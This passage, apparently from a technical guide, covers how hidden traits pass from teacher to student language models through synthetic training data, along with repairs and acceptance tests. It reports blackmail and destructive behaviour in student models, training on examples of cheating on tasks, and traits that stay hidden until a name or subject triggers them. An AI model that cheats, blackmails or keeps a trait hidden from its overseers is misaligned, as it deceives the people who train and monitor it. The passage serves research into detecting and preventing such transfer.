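| Many groups carry the trait, and no small swap removes it | Change the teacher | Profile the new teacher, and test the student's capabilities |

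For a hereditary trait, rewriting is usually the best repair to try first. Filtering is still worthwhile for blatant examples, but the developer should replace the removed examples with new answers to the same prompts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* offers another way to check the finished corpus, by recovering a prompt that reflects what a model learns from the dataset as a whole. When researchers had selected the data to convey a trait, that trait often appeared by name in the recovered prompt.

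The final test should not resemble the rewritten examples too closely. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios like those in their test improved its score on that test but did not reduce misbehavior in a separate audit. A developer who rewrites school stories to correct strictness should therefore test the student model on something other than schools.

Every comparison also needs several random seeds. The blackmail rates of Conmy's three students ranged only from 21% to 31%, but Dang and colleagues trained three students on the filtered plans, and their destructive rates ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points. With that much variation and three seeds per repair, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 21 points, so the comparison might not distinguish a repair that cut the rate in half from one that did nothing.

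## Building a corpus from a model's own outputs

Many developers train a model on text written by that model or an earlier version of it. Hidden traits should pass from teacher to student most easily in this setting because the two share a starting point.

A model that trains on its own unaltered answers has nothing to inherit, though. At the start of training, the average push on its weights θ is

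Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇ ln p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇p_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. Each answer pushes the weights in some direction, but the pushes cancel out on average. Shimabucoro and colleagues found something close to this. Models that trained on their own answers wrote slightly shorter text afterwards, and when they judged pairs of answers, they still agreed with the original model more than 80% of the time.

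A model trained on a self-generated corpus therefore learns mostly from the differences between itself and the model that wrote the corpus. The writer may have had instructions that the trained model never sees, or it may be a later version with more training. Sampling at a lower temperature also creates a difference, as does using a judge to keep only some of the answers. The developer may want only some of these differences.

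### Where the prompts come from

Self-Instruct, an influential early method, starts with a small set of tasks that people wrote. The model reads a few, writes similar ones, and answers them. Magpie, a later method, uses no examples and gives a chat model only the start of a chat template, up to the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message that a user might send and answers it.

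With Magpie, the teacher decides what the corpus is about as well as what the answers say. Its dispositions can therefore enter twice, and the KL divergence splits neatly into two parts:

total expression = expression in the prompts + average expression in the answers

Suppose a strict teacher model sets 6% of its invented requests in schools, and a neutral one sets 3% there. The first part is then 0.06 ln(0.06/0.03) + 0.94 ln(0.94/0.97), or about 0.012 nats per prompt. SFT usually trains only on the answers, so the strict teacher's student wouldn't learn to write these requests. But it would train on twice as many answers about schools as the neutral teacher's student.

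Current pipelines often take the subject from a source other than the model. Reflection AI started with real user queries. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) extracted 620,000 topics from Wikipedia pages for *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* and had models write textbook-style passages about them, sometimes with a specified style and audience. To instill a particular character, developers often write prompts about situations where that character would matter.

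| Source of prompts | Who chooses the subject | Freedom left in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | People at first, then the model | Anything from a one-word label to an essay |
| Magpie | The model | Depends on the requests it invents |
| Real user queries | Users | Mixed, with much advice and creative writing |
| Encyclopedia topics with a style and audience | The developer, from an outside list | Examples, argument and wording |
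| Situations that test a character | The developer | The decision, the reasons and the tone |
| Requests to describe oneself | The developer | Nearly everything about the self-description |

A developer who wants little of the teacher's character in the corpus should probably avoid letting the teacher choose the subjects. Real users' queries have biases too, since they reflect who uses chatbots and for what, but those biases don't come from the teacher.

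### Instilling a character on purpose

Leakage can also be useful. Google DeepMind concluded from its work on hereditary traits that if a developer can give a teacher model a behavior, for example through reinforcement learning, that behavior becomes easier to transfer later. A company might do the expensive work once and let later models inherit the behavior.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for doing this. They gave each of 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one, to three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). For each character, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous character's constitution, for instance, describes an assistant that is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

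In the first training stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the student answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the student to favor GLM's answers over its own. Some prompts came from a general dataset. The researchers wrote others, several for each statement in the constitution, and had a Llama model add more. The prompts related to the constitution made this stage much more sample-efficient, so a prompt's relevance to a trait may matter as much as its openness.

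In the second stage, the student wrote its own training data. It answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, including one that asked for a long Wikipedia-style biography. Two copies of the student also held 2,000 conversations of ten turns each, usually with little or no guidance about the topic. A Llama model with a relaxed character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Two sarcastic copies had a very detailed conversation about watching paint dry. The researchers fine-tuned the student on all 12,000 transcripts.

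This second stage combines shared weights with very open prompts, and it seems to have made the characters more stable. In one test, the original model wrote an ordinary first reply, and the trained model then had to respond to "Tell me more." A classifier tried to identify the character from the second reply. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was higher after both stages than after the first alone:

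| Model | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The training also affected traits that the constitutions didn't mention. The researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and had it silently choose one to adopt. A judge then inferred the choice from the model's reply. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Models trained on that character or a similar one became less arrogant as well as more caring.

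However, nobody trained a comparison model on 12,000 ordinary transcripts or on narrower prompts, so the improvement might come partly from additional training. GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher and also judged which traits the models chose, which could favor models that write like it. Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except with the malicious character. This seems slightly too generous, since Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both benevolent characters.

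Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a related method. The researchers first trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini as having certain traits or values, then fine-tuned it on synthetic chats in which it shows them. The chat stage instilled the traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data. Maiya and colleagues used the opposite order, with demonstrations before self-description. The two projects used different models and tests, so their results don't establish which order works better.

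### Selecting answers for a wanted property

A developer can also choose among the teacher's answers without changing the teacher. Active inheritance, a method from Shimabucoro and colleagues, samples several answers to each prompt and trains the student on the one with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures an unwanted property such as toxicity. The score can be anything a program can compute, such as length or variety of vocabulary. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed commercial models, and the answers can come from more than one teacher.

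This selection increased length by up to 116% and lexical diversity by up to 43%, and cut toxicity by up to 40%. Training on unselected answers, by contrast, had raised toxicity in most of the students.

Selection can change a corpus a lot. If no two answers tie, picking the best of k shifts the distribution of answers by

ln k − (k − 1)/k

nats. With 4 candidates, that is 0.64 nats per answer, and with 10 it is 1.40. The invented owl-loving teacher's stories differed from the neutral teacher's by only about 0.30 nats, so a modest selection rule could easily have a larger effect on the text than the teacher's disposition does.

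The selection rule may also favor traits the developer didn't intend. For example, the longest story in a set of ten might also be the one that explains its moral most fully. In an extreme case, Long and Paulo created a preference for elephants by choosing which random numbers to leave out of training. It therefore makes sense to compare the selected answers with a random sample of the rejected ones, especially on traits the score doesn't measure.

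### A budget for the whole corpus

Once the developer has estimated expression for each kind of prompt, it can add up the estimates. In this invented corpus of 100,000 examples, the estimates are in nats and compare the chosen teacher with a neutral one.

| Part of the corpus | Examples | Nats per example | Total nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 0.30 | 6,000 |
| Advice | 30,000 | 0.05 | 1,500 |
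| Checked sums | 50,000 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Whole corpus | 100,000 | | 7,550 |

Stories are a fifth of the examples but account for 79% of the expression. Replacing 10,000 stories with sums would cut the total by 40%, to 4,560 nats, while replacing 10,000 advice answers would cut it by only 6%.

The total measures how much evidence the corpus contains about which teacher wrote it, so a 40% cut in the total doesn't mean that the student would take up 40% less of the trait. A perfect judge who knew both teachers' probabilities could gain 50 nats from the sums alone, enough to turn even odds into about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. That judge would be practically certain of the teacher before and after the cut.

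Unlike such a judge, a student may learn a lot from some differences and nothing from others, as Kim and Choi found with number lists. Some of the 7,550 nats may also be unrelated to the trait. The budget is therefore most useful for deciding which part of the corpus to examine first. Only training a student can show whether changing that part helps.

The budget also adds up examples as if the effect of each did not depend on the rest of the corpus, which is a poor assumption when some of the data comes from a clean teacher.

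### Keeping variety while narrowing the prompts

Replacing stories with arithmetic problems gives the student model fewer examples of plot, dialogue and tone, and the narrower corpus may make it worse at requests without a single right answer.

Chen and colleagues found good evidence that variety helps in general. They trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters on mixtures of real and synthetic text. To measure variety, they had a language model sort small random samples of the synthetic text into clusters, then divided the number of clusters by the number of samples per cluster. Ten passages in five pairs score 2.5, while ten passages in two groups of five score 0.4. Datasets with higher scores generally produced better models, both after pretraining and fine-tuning. But the benchmarks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so they don't measure how variety affects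 a model's stories or advice.

Their results also suggest a way to make each prompt more specific without making the corpus less varied. Covering more topics usually helped, but generating too many passages per topic made the text repetitive. Specifying different styles and audiences gave the best results. "Tell me a story" leaves more open than "Write a story for eight-year-olds about a ferry cook who loses a key", but 20,000 different prompts like the second would probably produce a wider range of stories than 20,000 repetitions of the first.

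If such details reduced expression from 0.30 to 0.12 nats per story, the budget would fall 48%, to 3,950 nats, and the developer would keep all 20,000 stories. The details should be chosen at random from outside lists, because a teacher that invents them could reintroduce its preferences through the prompts. They should also leave out the trait itself, since a student can learn strictness even from a neutral teacher's stories if the prompts asked for it.

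Using several teachers reduces the influence of each one, although they may share habits, such as comparing time to a river. Another option is to mix in human text. Chen and colleagues found that a balanced ratio of real to synthetic tokens worked best and that too much synthetic text could hurt performance. Human text has its own opinions and stereotypes, but they don't come from the teacher.

### When clean data strengthens a trait

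Mixing in text from an unbiased teacher is often an effective safeguard. In a subliminal learning study by Schrodi and colleagues, taking 25% of the data from such a teacher nearly eliminated the transfer of the other teacher's bias. But the result can be very different if something in the prompts reveals which teacher wrote the answer.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 answers that contained nothing but a list of integers. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael.

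The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. These lists contained no German either, and the model that wrote them had not been told to use it. Yet the new student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else 0%. Clarke and colleagues call the effect homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific idea that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

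The extra training doesn't explain the German answers, because a student trained for just as many steps on the German teacher's 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. When the total was fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was 0% if all the lists came from the German teacher, 58.7% if 30% did, and 0% if none did. Removing the names from the prompts eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested.

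A plausible explanation is that the clean lists help the student link the trait to the name Michael. When every example has both a list of numbers and the name, the student can link the teacher's unusual answers to either. It tends to link them to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the unusual pattern, which makes the student more likely to link the pattern to the name.

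Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when a chat prompt contains the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

n_p is the number of examples from the teacher with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the two kinds of example match. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 examples from the German teacher alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

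The formula gets the general shape right, but it can't explain why Gemma 3 4B, trained on 100,000 lists from the German teacher and no clean data, answered Michael in German 74% of the time in one run.

The effect also occurs with data other than hidden patterns in numbers. After training on 600 outdated bird names in answers to Michael, Qwen rarely wrote like someone from the 19th century. When the training data also included 20,000 answers that gave other users current bird names, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. Another experiment used examples of cheating on tasks, paired with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When these examples made up all of the training data, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction. The rate was 15.7% when they made up 20% of the data and the rest were Qwen's own honest answers under a normal instruction.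 With this mix, Qwen's rate under the normal instruction was only 4.5%, close to its rate before the training.

These experiments used small models and data that the researchers built to show the effect, and most trained only a small set of added parameters. But a developer could easily create similar conditions by accident. If a strict teacher model wrote all the school stories and a neutral one wrote the rest, the student model might become strict only when a conversation mentions school. Clarke and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that distill several specialist models into one, since each specialist's domain could act as a trigger.

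Assigning teachers to prompts at random should reduce the risk, because the subject would no longer indicate the teacher. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing templates and tags that identify the source, though they haven't tested this. Rewriting one group of prompts with another model, as in the repair for blackmail, could also leave the original trait attached to the prompts that the developer didn't rewrite.

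A trigger that never appears in the corpus seems much less dangerous. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse requests that contained certain trigger words, which they did at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts refused only about 1% of triggered requests. Students that instead learned from the teachers' probabilities for every possible next token refused 57.5% on average. For traits of this kind, distilling from sampled text appears safer than distilling from full probabilities.

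### A trait over ten generations

If each version of a model writes data for the next, a trait might fade, persist or build up. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a preference for owls. They fine-tuned each of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that named the owl, and each copy then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists. A filter removed any continuations that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining continuations and wrote the lists for the next generation, and the process continued for ten generations.

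The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about animals. The first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth still did in 21.1%. After the first generation, the rate fell by only about a tenth of its value per generation. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

These rates probably overstate what a typical teacher would cause, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because many of their lists would pass the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, the share of lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly with text, few of its lists passed, and the trait disappeared.

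When tested without Qwen's default system prompt, the tenth-generation students seemed to have lost the trait, and didn't mention owls once in 180 answers. But their internal states were still shifted in the same direction as the owl teachers'. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. The students had apparently kept the preference but learned to show it only in the setting they had trained in.

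Every generation restarted from the original model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps training the latest version, in which case the trait might accumulate. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Roe and colleagues that also restarted from the original model each round. In that study, seven traits expressed in ordinary text mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

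Comparing each version only with the one before it could be misleading. From the first to the tenth generation, most of these comparisons would show little change or a slight improvement, even though the model still mentioned owls far more often than the original did. A developer should therefore keep the original model, or a student of a neutral teacher, as a permanent control.

### Acceptance tests

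Before the main training run, the developer can decide which checks the corpus must pass. One check requires only the data and a model to analyze it. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes a method called GradDiff that identified the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* datasets without labeled examples of it. This is useful because a developer can't write a test for a trait that nobody has thought of.

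The main check compares trial students with a neutral teacher's students, using a corpus close to full size. Both groups take the same tests, which should cover several traits at once, as in a confusion matrix.

| Test | Example for strictness | Reason to reject the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | Write a story about a new employee who keeps arriving late | Strictness leads to good results more often than in the control students' stories |
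| Closed prompts | Choose between a warning and dismissal | The students choose dismissal more often than the controls do |
| Prompts with a possible trigger | Repeat both tests with school settings and with any name or tag that marks part of the corpus | The difference appears only with the trigger |
| Different system prompts | Repeat both tests with the usual instructions and with none | The difference appears in either setting |
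| Wanted traits and skills | Ask for patient advice and for a varied set of stories | The students do worse than the controls |

Open-ended and closed-ended tests can give different results, as they did for Llama 3's politics. A student model could always choose a warning over dismissal when given the two options, yet still write stories in which everyone learns a lesson from a dismissal. The open-ended test prompts should also differ from the prompts in the corpus.

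Some of a student's apparent skill on a closed benchmark may also come from its teacher's preparation for that test. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had it write lists of numbers. A small Qwen student trained on those lists scored 56.3% on the test questions, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher lacked this preparation. On GPQA, a harder science test, the corresponding gap was only 1.5 points, or three questions, which could easily be chance. At least one closed test should therefore be new to both teacher and student.

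The developer should also set the allowed difference in advance. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, and runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. Even if the two groups' averages were equal, the developer would need about nine students in each group to rule out a larger increase with 95% confidence. With three in each, finding "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the increase is within the limit.

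If the students pass the closed tests but fail the open ones, the stories and advice are the obvious parts of the corpus to change first. The developer could add details to those prompts or have another model answer a random share of them. The developer then needs to rerun the open tests and also the closed ones, with and without the possible triggers, because new clean answers can make a trait depend on a trigger as well as weaken it.
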